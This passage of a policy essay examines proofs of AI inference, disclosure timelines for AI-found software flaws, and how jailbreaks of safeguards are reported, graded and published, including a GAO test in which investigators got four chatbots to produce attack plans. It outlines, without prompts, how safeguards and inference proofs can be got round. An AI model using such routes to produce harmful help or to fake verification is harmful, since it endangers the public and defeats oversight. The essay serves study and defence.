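| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply | A sample of the steps behind a reply |
| Time compared with running the model | About 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
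| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB | About 8 MB |

The times are not strictly comparable because their baselines differ. FlashProve's figure, for instance, compares proving time with the time an efficient commercial set-up needs to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

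Checking a sample works because large-scale cheating is hard to miss:

chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − share of bad steps)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps in the sample. If half the steps were bad, ten checks would catch the cheat 99.9% of the time. But a provider can generate proofs in private until one happens to pass, and at those odds it would need only about 1,000 attempts. Song therefore uses 315 checks. Even so, at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every response and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 checks and cost about 6.6 times as much.

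All three systems seem to need too much computation to use routinely with every answer. Song suggests that a provider could instead commit to all its calculations and prove a random 1% of them. An evaluator that already holds the weights can use even less computation by rerunning the prompt and comparing the results with a short fingerprint of the original calculation.

### Could a developer prove a test score?

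A dangerous capability evaluation is a one-off, so a developer could spend much more on proving each answer than a chatbot service could. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one graphics processor.

Ideally, the developer would publish one commitment to the weights and another to the questions and answers, then prove that this model got 58% on this test. Readers would know the score was genuine without seeing the questions. Bricman raised this possibility in 2023, but none of the three systems does it yet. Sable and FlashProve-Next both require the checker to know the prompt, so anyone checking the proof would see the hazardous question.

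Proving that answers were graded correctly is harder than proving that a model produced them. A simple rule is enough to grade multiple-choice questions, but long answers about laboratory work need either human experts or a second model. No proof can cover the experts' judgement, and the developer would also have to prove the second model's calculation.

A proof also would not show whether the developer ran the right test. Reuel and colleagues compared results that several organisations had reported for the same models and measures, and found differences above a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Two organisations that used different prompts or tools could each prove a different score for the same model. A developer could also prove a reassuringly low score that came from a flawed test or poor elicitation.

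For the next few years, proofs will probably be most useful for showing that customers are using the same model an evaluator tested. The evaluator would publish the commitment to the weights with its findings, and customers could check occasional answers against it. Without an evaluator, customers would learn little about the model from a commitment. Song cites an attack in which a provider fills a nominally huge model with weights that contribute almost nothing.

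Even this link would not cover safeguards that are separate from the model. For instance, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, so a proof about the weights alone might not show which of them had answered.

| Method | What it hides | What it proves | What one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | A statement, until its author reveals it | The statement existed by a certain date and has not changed | The author, for its truth and completeness |
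| Hashmark | Answers that are hard to guess | An answer matches the one the experts agreed on | The experts, and the developer's account of its score |
| Double Blind Evals | The questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator | The enclave ran software with the expected hashes | The chip makers, any code that nobody inspected and, in the pilot, Google |
| FlashProve | The weights | The committed model, in its whole-number version, produced the token checked | Whoever vouches for the committed model, and the proving software |
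| Sable | Very little | The committed model, in its whole-number version, produced the whole reply | The same as for FlashProve |
| FlashProve-Next | The weights and any hidden instructions | Most of the calculation and most of the tokens followed the committed rules | The same, and that the provider did not cheat below the limit |

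## How long should disclosure be delayed?

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a finding secret now and later prove that it had the finding at the time. How long the developer should wait before disclosing depends mostly on what defenders can do in the meantime. Computer security has a settled practice for software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes once it is fixed or a deadline passes. AI is making the usual deadlines hard to keep, and a finding about what a model can do may have no fix to wait for.

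### From private report to publication

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's rules for flaws that its models find in other people's software. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. Anthropic then reports it privately to the software's maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code, with a suggested fix if it has one.
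2. The maintainer checks the report. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic takes the flaw to an outside coordinator.
3. The maintainer writes a fix and releases it as a patch.
4. If there is no patch after 30 days for a serious flaw, or 45 days for any other, Anthropic publishes anyway. It may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days.
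5. If the patch comes first, Anthropic normally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry. A vendor that leaves a flaw unrepaired saves money, while its customers bear much of the cost of an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to argue that a vendor left to itself will patch later than is best for society, and that a deadline can correct this.

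In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and other colleagues also studied real flaws from the early 2000s, using records from CERT, a US coordination centre, and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a patch were 1% a day, for example, disclosure would raise it to about 2.5% and cut the median wait from 69 days to 27.

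*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006) examined how disclosure affects attacks, using data from honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers and record their attacks. Attacks fell after vendors patched flaws that were already public, but spiked and then declined after vendors patched flaws that had been secret, presumably because the patches showed attackers where to look. The researchers could not choose at random which flaws became public, so other differences between the flaws may explain part of both results. The studies also date from a time when people did nearly all of this work by hand.

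### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws and limited access to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered the partners and these organisations up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

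*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a long technical post describing tests by Anthropic's researchers. They withheld over 99% of the flaws they had found because nobody had patched them yet, and could discuss only a few, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. They also reported a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had managed it twice in several hundred attempts.

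For most of the rest, readers had to take Anthropic's word. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of 15 reports and attack programs, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They pointed out that the hashed files could even be empty. The 15 documents also cover only a tiny fraction of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic said it had found.

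Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was surprised by how little evidence came with Anthropic's announcement and wondered whether it was mostly marketing. His complaint was fair, but publishing the flaws as evidence would have revealed them to attackers, so the better remedy was to let outsiders test the model.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Several of the scores came from Anthropic, and others from the UK's AI Security Institute and independent researchers.

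Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were spending much more to find them, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The announcement therefore seems right about a large advance in writing attacks, but it may have overstated the advance in finding flaws.

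Anthropic widened access gradually. It added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it moved its partners into a programme with three levels of access, open to qualifying security professionals. Confidentiality agreements had also kept partners from sharing what they found. According to Tech Brew, the partners had asked for these agreements, and Anthropic later changed them so that important information could spread.

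### What the public ledger shows

Anthropic has published a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software since 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
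| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the same outside check, so the rows do not form a single sequence. About one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

Beside these totals is a ledger of 7,349 hashes, each standing for the details of one finding. Anthropic reveals more about each finding as it moves towards publication:

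| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the date of discovery and the severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the name of the software, the type of flaw and, normally, the document behind the hash |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can download the document and check it against its hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot hide its mistakes by deleting them.

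An opened entry is good evidence because it names real software whose maintainers can confirm the flaw, and the matching hash shows that Anthropic did not rewrite its report after seeing the fix. Those opened so far include flaws in the Linux kernel and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. But the ledger covers fewer than a fifth of the candidates, and a sealed entry shows only that some document exists.

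The ledger is also weak evidence of when Anthropic found a flaw, because the company takes the commitment dates from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the ledger had no updates from its launch in May until about the start of September. A hash added when updates resumed could carry a date from the spring.

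Sceptics have used the ledger to argue that the project has achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. This is lower than Anthropic's count of 629, probably because many patched flaws are still sealed. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, which it took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But private reporting is meant to prevent attacks, so a low number would also be expected if it were working.

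VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and suggested that other people were finding the flaws first. The ledger doesn't support this, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a second copy of one of its own findings. But the company had been overcounting. After removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, it reported fewer disclosed flaws in November than in October.

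The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but that rate may not hold for the other roughly 31,000 candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Real flaws are probably harder to find in curl than in most software because it has already had so much scrutiny, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the total.

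### Too many flaws and too little time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding software flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some had asked the company to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports.

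The backlog has since grown. Between late May and early November, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, while the company reported about 21. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but each one takes time to check. Anthropic now also offers to send maintainers unreviewed reports if they ask (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves.

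All this would seem to call for longer deadlines. But AI also makes secrecy less useful, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The effect depends on the monthly chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The chances in this table are invented:

| Monthly chance of discovery | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
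| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% |

A 90-day wait is fairly safe if the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is 1% a month. At 10% a month, an attacker will find it before the deadline in more than a quarter of cases, and users will not know they need protection.

A patch also reveals more than it used to. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview sorted through 100 known Linux flaws, picked 40 that looked exploitable, and wrote working attacks for more than half of the 40. One of the harder attacks, which would once have taken a skilled person days or weeks, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The spike in attacks that Arora and Telang saw after a secret flaw was patched could now come almost immediately.

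In November 2026, two of the most prominent groups that find software flaws decided that the argument for faster disclosure was stronger. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, had given vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them to the vendor, whether or not there was a patch. That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut in its own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 or 45.

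Project Zero is moving gradually because vendors objected to a sudden change. They said a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. It might also lead vendors to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others, or to give up on deadlines they could not meet. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

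After a patch, Anthropic will still normally hold back the technical details for 30 days, while Project Zero has dropped its extra 30-day wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the details from the patch almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's Linux test supports her argument. The wait may still stop attackers who lack a capable model, but their number will fall each year.

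Anthropic gives serious flaws a shorter deadline, but Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much harm attackers can do with a flaw, not how likely they are to find it. A shorter deadline could still be sensible if it makes overworked maintainers deal with serious flaws first.

Shorter deadlines will probably not speed up fixes as much as disclosure did in the early 2000s. A software company that fears bad publicity can move staff onto a repair, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings may have no more time. Arora and Telang's evidence is therefore a better guide to how Microsoft will respond than to how a small open-source project will. A tested patch or paid help is likely to speed up fixes in such projects more than a stricter deadline would. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan under which maintainers decide who learns of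 a flaw first, which gives them at least some control over the timing.

### Findings that have no patch

The Frontier Model Forum would keep a model's specific weaknesses private until the developer fixes them, but would also allow wider sharing "after a preset amount of time (e.g., 12 months)". Without a time limit, a weakness that nobody could fix might stay secret forever. After the time limit, the developer may share the information more widely but does not have to publish it. The Forum does not explain why 12 months would be the right period.

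A dangerous capability is even harder to fix than a weakness in a safeguard, because the developer can restrict only its own model. Delaying disclosure therefore helps mainly if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Mythos Preview's partners, for example, knew what to do during the delay. Nobody could patch the model's ability to find flaws, but they could use it to search their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. For a finding about biology, 12 months might be long enough for DNA synthesis companies to update their screening software, but probably not for scientists to develop and distribute a vaccine. If nobody outside the company knows about the finding, even several years may achieve nothing. On the first day of the delay, a developer should therefore tell the people who can prepare, and it should base the length of the delay on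 the time needed for the defence they are working on.

The details may also become less dangerous with time. A method for getting harmful answers from one hosted model is useless once the developer withdraws that model, unless it works on the successor too. Other models may gain the same capability within a year. If Epoch AI's estimate is right and other developers kept to the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at writing attacks by about November 2026, probably before a 12-month silence about that skill ended.

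But delay also makes the evidence less useful to honest readers. A regulator or customer deciding whether to trust a model needs the test results at release. A year later, the results can show whether the developer behaved responsibly, but the model may already have been replaced. Mythos Preview had a slightly better successor, Mythos 5, within about two months.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by releasing different parts of a finding at different times. Anthropic did so in April, when it announced the capability immediately and kept the individual flaws secret. The announcement was an idea hazard, but it also gave everyone who runs software a reason to prepare. For a biological finding, a developer could publish the level of risk when it releases the model, and the general test method once its safeguards are ready. It might never publish the conversations in which the model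 was most helpful.

Some flaws fall between a software bug and a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, that halves the effective length of its keys. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, a short delay that was harmless because nobody was using HAWK yet. The company asked what researchers should do if a model broke a method already in use. A replacement could take years to reach every device, so a 30-day deadline would mostly help attackers. Project Zero has made rare exceptions to its deadlines for such problems, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says it will make more.

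Long or flexible delays can easily become permanent. When the date arrives, the reasons for keeping quiet often still hold, and publishing takes work that nobody outside the company is asking for. Disclosure runs late even for software flaws, where the rules are clearest. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten flaws that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In November, the company confirmed that it had withheld some serious flaws for more than 90 days, and gave the software's maintainers another 30. It may have been right to wait, given how many reports those maintainers had. But outsiders could notice the delay only because Anthropic had published both a deadline and a ledger.

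A developer that withholds a capability finding could publish a hash of the full result and the date on which it will reconsider. On that date it would either release the details or give a new reason for keeping them secret, and an independent expert who had read the details could say whether the reason was sound. Automatic publication makes sense for most software flaws, because attackers will probably find them soon anyway, but it would be reckless for a working route to a pathogen. For that kind of finding, the developer should have to decide again at the deadline without being committed to publishing.

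## How should weaknesses in a model's safeguards be reported?

Someone who finds a jailbreak should normally report it privately to the developer first, as with a software flaw. But many developers have no suitable channel for these reports, and software rules about patches and deadlines only partly fit jailbreaks. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that AI models need their own reporting process.

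### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A fix for a jailbreak may be less complete than a software patch, and it may have side effects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company trained in June to block one method of bypassing the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. It blocked that method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A rule such as "publish after the fix" therefore needs a definition of "fixed".

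When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a company that fixes its own model and then publishes the jailbreak exposes the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Whoever finds a flaw has to work out which companies it affects and fill in a different form for each.

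The most convincing proof that a jailbreak works is the harmful answer it produced, but that answer may itself be dangerous, for example if it gives instructions for a weapon. If the answer is an image of child sexual abuse, even possessing it may be a crime. For weapons, a researcher can reduce the risk by sending the developer the method and a redacted answer, since the developer can run the method on its own model to see the rest.

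### Missing channels

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of current practice. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a nonprofit that runs AI safety research, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Gleave's organisation might gain work from the changes they propose, but both men have first-hand experience of the problem because they look for jailbreaks themselves.

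In August 2026 they wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. SpaceXAI directed reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address redacted evidence of a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

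Even a researcher who knows where to send a report takes a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks its developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three obstacles to fixing AI flaws. Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence.

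Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools built into its products. According to Longpre and colleagues, the programme does accept three of four categories of prompt-based attack, but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's two built-in reporting tools, a thumbs-down button with a choice of labels and a form for unlawful content. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works or guarantees that anyone will act on the report.

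Google is probably right that jailbreaks as a whole will take years to solve. But developers can often block an individual jailbreak much sooner, as Anthropic did in June. If a fix does take years, the developer has even more reason to want to hear about the problem early.

### Who must stay silent, and for how long?

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay people who find jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with much looser rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms as follows:

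| Programme | Who may take part | What they may publish | May they tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts and who sign an NDA | Nothing about any jailbreak without express consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biological and similar weapons | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts and who sign an NDA | Nothing without consent, since the NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages | Unclear |
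| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone, without an NDA | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave hoped that other developers would copy the cyber programme, and named no equivalent at OpenAI.

They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the company opened the cyber programme after the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. The timing supports this explanation, but Anthropic also has a better reason for caution in biology, since updating a model cannot undo the release of a pathogen.

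That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret for a long time, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from saying, after the fix, that she found a serious jailbreak and that the company took six weeks to repair it. It is an even weaker reason to leave her unsure whether she may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Strict nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) can also discourage people from reporting privately. Someone who will not accept permanent silence can keep the jailbreak secret or post it on social media, where attackers will see it before the developer has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks choose to post them. They would let an NDA cover harmful answers and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also add exceptions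 for telling governments and other affected developers.

Finally, they complain that each company grades the reports about its own models, usually by unpublished rules. The argument over Fable 5 showed that a lot can depend on these grades. Developers like to advertise that their safeguards withstood expert testing, so they have a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to act.

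### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a series of prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon reportedly shared the finding with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* adds that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

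On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

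Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tested less capable models, including some from other developers, and reported that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

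Anthropic wanted its model back, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report and the other models to check. Moussouris's opinion adds some support, though she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. On the public evidence, the order looks out of proportion to the flaw, though the government may have had other information.

The episode gave developers two conflicting incentives. A company that can lose its best model within hours has a strong reason to find and fix jailbreaks before officials hear of them. Soon after the episode, Anthropic opened its cyber programme and promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But a company also has a reason to keep reports confidential, or to avoid inviting them, if even a minor one might get a product shut down.

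Outside researchers now also know that calling the US government can get a faster response than filling in a form on a website. Whatever Amazon intended, a rival could exploit this by exaggerating a small flaw. A more cautious researcher might not report a modest finding for fear that the government would overreact.

### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A grader scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

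| Question | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts |
| How many tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Only with skilled prompting and many retries | On the first or second try |
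| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the grader can raise but not lower. The grader might raise it, for example, if there will be no fix for a long time or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

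Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. But as widely available models become more capable, the same dangerous help gets a lower score. If several developers' models share a weakness, each developer could call it minor by pointing to the others, and none would have much reason to fix it.

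The score on the fourth question depends partly on what the reporter does, because publishing the weakness raises it. That is reasonable for an estimate of danger, but it means a score may be low partly because the reporter signed a non-disclosure agreement. Developers should therefore publish the four separate scores as well as the final level.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero on this scale. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which a low score would have helped it, which is a reason for outsiders to test it on other cases. It is somewhat reassuring that Amazon also worked on the scale. The draft doesn't specify who grades the findings. If the developer still does, a published scale will help outsiders dispute a grade but will not remove the developer's incentive to choose a low one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave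 suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and having the company publish how often its leaders overrule that expert.

The scale covers only cyberattacks. A developer could publish a similar scale for biology without revealing any jailbreak, because the questions describe kinds of harm and effort.

### A clearing house and a common form

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT coordination centre that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would check researchers' identities, accept reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Developers would jointly fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish figures on how common and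 severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

An independent grade might have been very useful in June, when the main assessments came from the company that had found the flaw and the company that wanted its product back. But the Fable 5 affair may make developers reluctant to join a body that alerts governments immediately. They might be more willing if governments promised to wait for the grade before acting, except in an emergency. A clearing house would also hold unrepaired jailbreaks that attackers would badly want to steal.

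FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, could do part of the job while avoiding such a collection. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.
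2. The reporter fills in at least six fields, or up to 30 for a detailed report. The form asks only for what is relevant to that kind of flaw.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. The reporter can download it and stop there, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.
4. If the reporter wants to send it, the software suggests recipients according to the models affected. They can include developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents.

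CERT can then take over the coordination. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT told Carnegie Mellon University, where the centre is based, that CERT could give a flaw a standard public identifier and make sure all affected suppliers and users heard about it.

The system saves the reporter a lot of work, but it also makes it easy to send a dangerous report to too many people. Someone who has found a biological jailbreak should not send the full prompts to a public incident database. The three opening questions give special treatment only to child sexual abuse material, so the reporter has to remember to remove weapons instructions. It would be safer to send the full method to affected developers and a short notice to everyone else.

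FLARE-AI also lacks some of the powers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for a clearing house. It passes on reports without settling disputes about severity, and developers can ignore them. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* described the website as a demonstration, so there is no evidence yet that the system gets flaws fixed faster.

### How the GAO reported its covert tests

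The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did not need developers' permission to test their safeguards. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that all four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. Two of the plans involved an explosive device and two involved the electrical grid. Every platform refused, removed content or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO called common techniques.

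GAO published the names of the four products, the kinds of attack, the time limit on the results and a table comparing the outcomes. It withheld the prompts, techniques and plans. It labelled the products A to D in the table without revealing which was which, so a reader who wanted help with a particular attack could not tell which product had given it.

Honest readers lost little by not knowing the platforms' names. GAO tested each platform once, on one kind of attack, so the results could not have supported a ranking. But the safeguards probably failed often against people as patient as these testers, although four tests cannot show exactly how often. If such testers had succeeded less than about 47% of the time on average, they would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all four tests.

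*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how GAO checked the plans. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether they could buy the materials. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. This description lets readers judge, without seeing the plans, that they were more than plausible-sounding text.

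How much the chatbots added is harder to judge. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots put it together in hours, when it would otherwise have taken weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so the time needed without one is an estimate. A fifth team with only a search engine would have helped readers judge how much difference the chatbots made, at almost no extra risk.

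GAO dated its report 16 October but did not release it until 18 November, at least five months after most of the spring testing. Whether or not GAO intended it, the delay gave the companies time to improve their safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies said they had done so. GAO tested only in the spring, so readers have only the companies' word that the safeguards improved.

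GAO also printed the companies' replies. According to Brinsa, one company explained in its reply that its moderation rules differ between groups of customers. That detail may be more useful to an attacker than anything in GAO's table. A body that carefully redacts its own findings should review the letters it attaches to them by the same standard.

The general findings were enough to get a political response, and Senator Maggie Hassan did not need to publish any prompts to make her case. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Hassan, who requested the study, will hold a hearing on AI risks in the new Congress.

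### What developers can publish about safeguards

The failure rate for single answers is a poor guide to whether a persistent person will get past a model's safeguards. In its reply to GAO, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and judged that only three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO still got a workable plan. If each answer had an independent 0.9% chance of being a failure, an attacker who got 100 answers would have about a 60% chance of at least one failure. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and a developer may close the attacker's account.

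Developers should therefore also publish how often testers reached their goal in a whole session. Most such figures are safe to disclose, because they describe how well the safeguards work without explaining how to defeat them:

| What to publish | What readers can judge from it | Details to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Test effort: hours, number of testers and their skills | Whether a good result means much | The prompts they tried |
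| Success rates for single answers and whole sessions | How often the safeguards fail, and against whom | Which narrow topics had the most failures |
| Number of jailbreaks reported, by severity | Whether outsiders are finding serious problems | Descriptions of methods that still work |
| Time to fix | How quickly the developer acts | Clues to which flaws remain open |
| Known limits and harmless requests blocked | What the safeguards are for and what they cost users | The exact wording or score that triggers a block |

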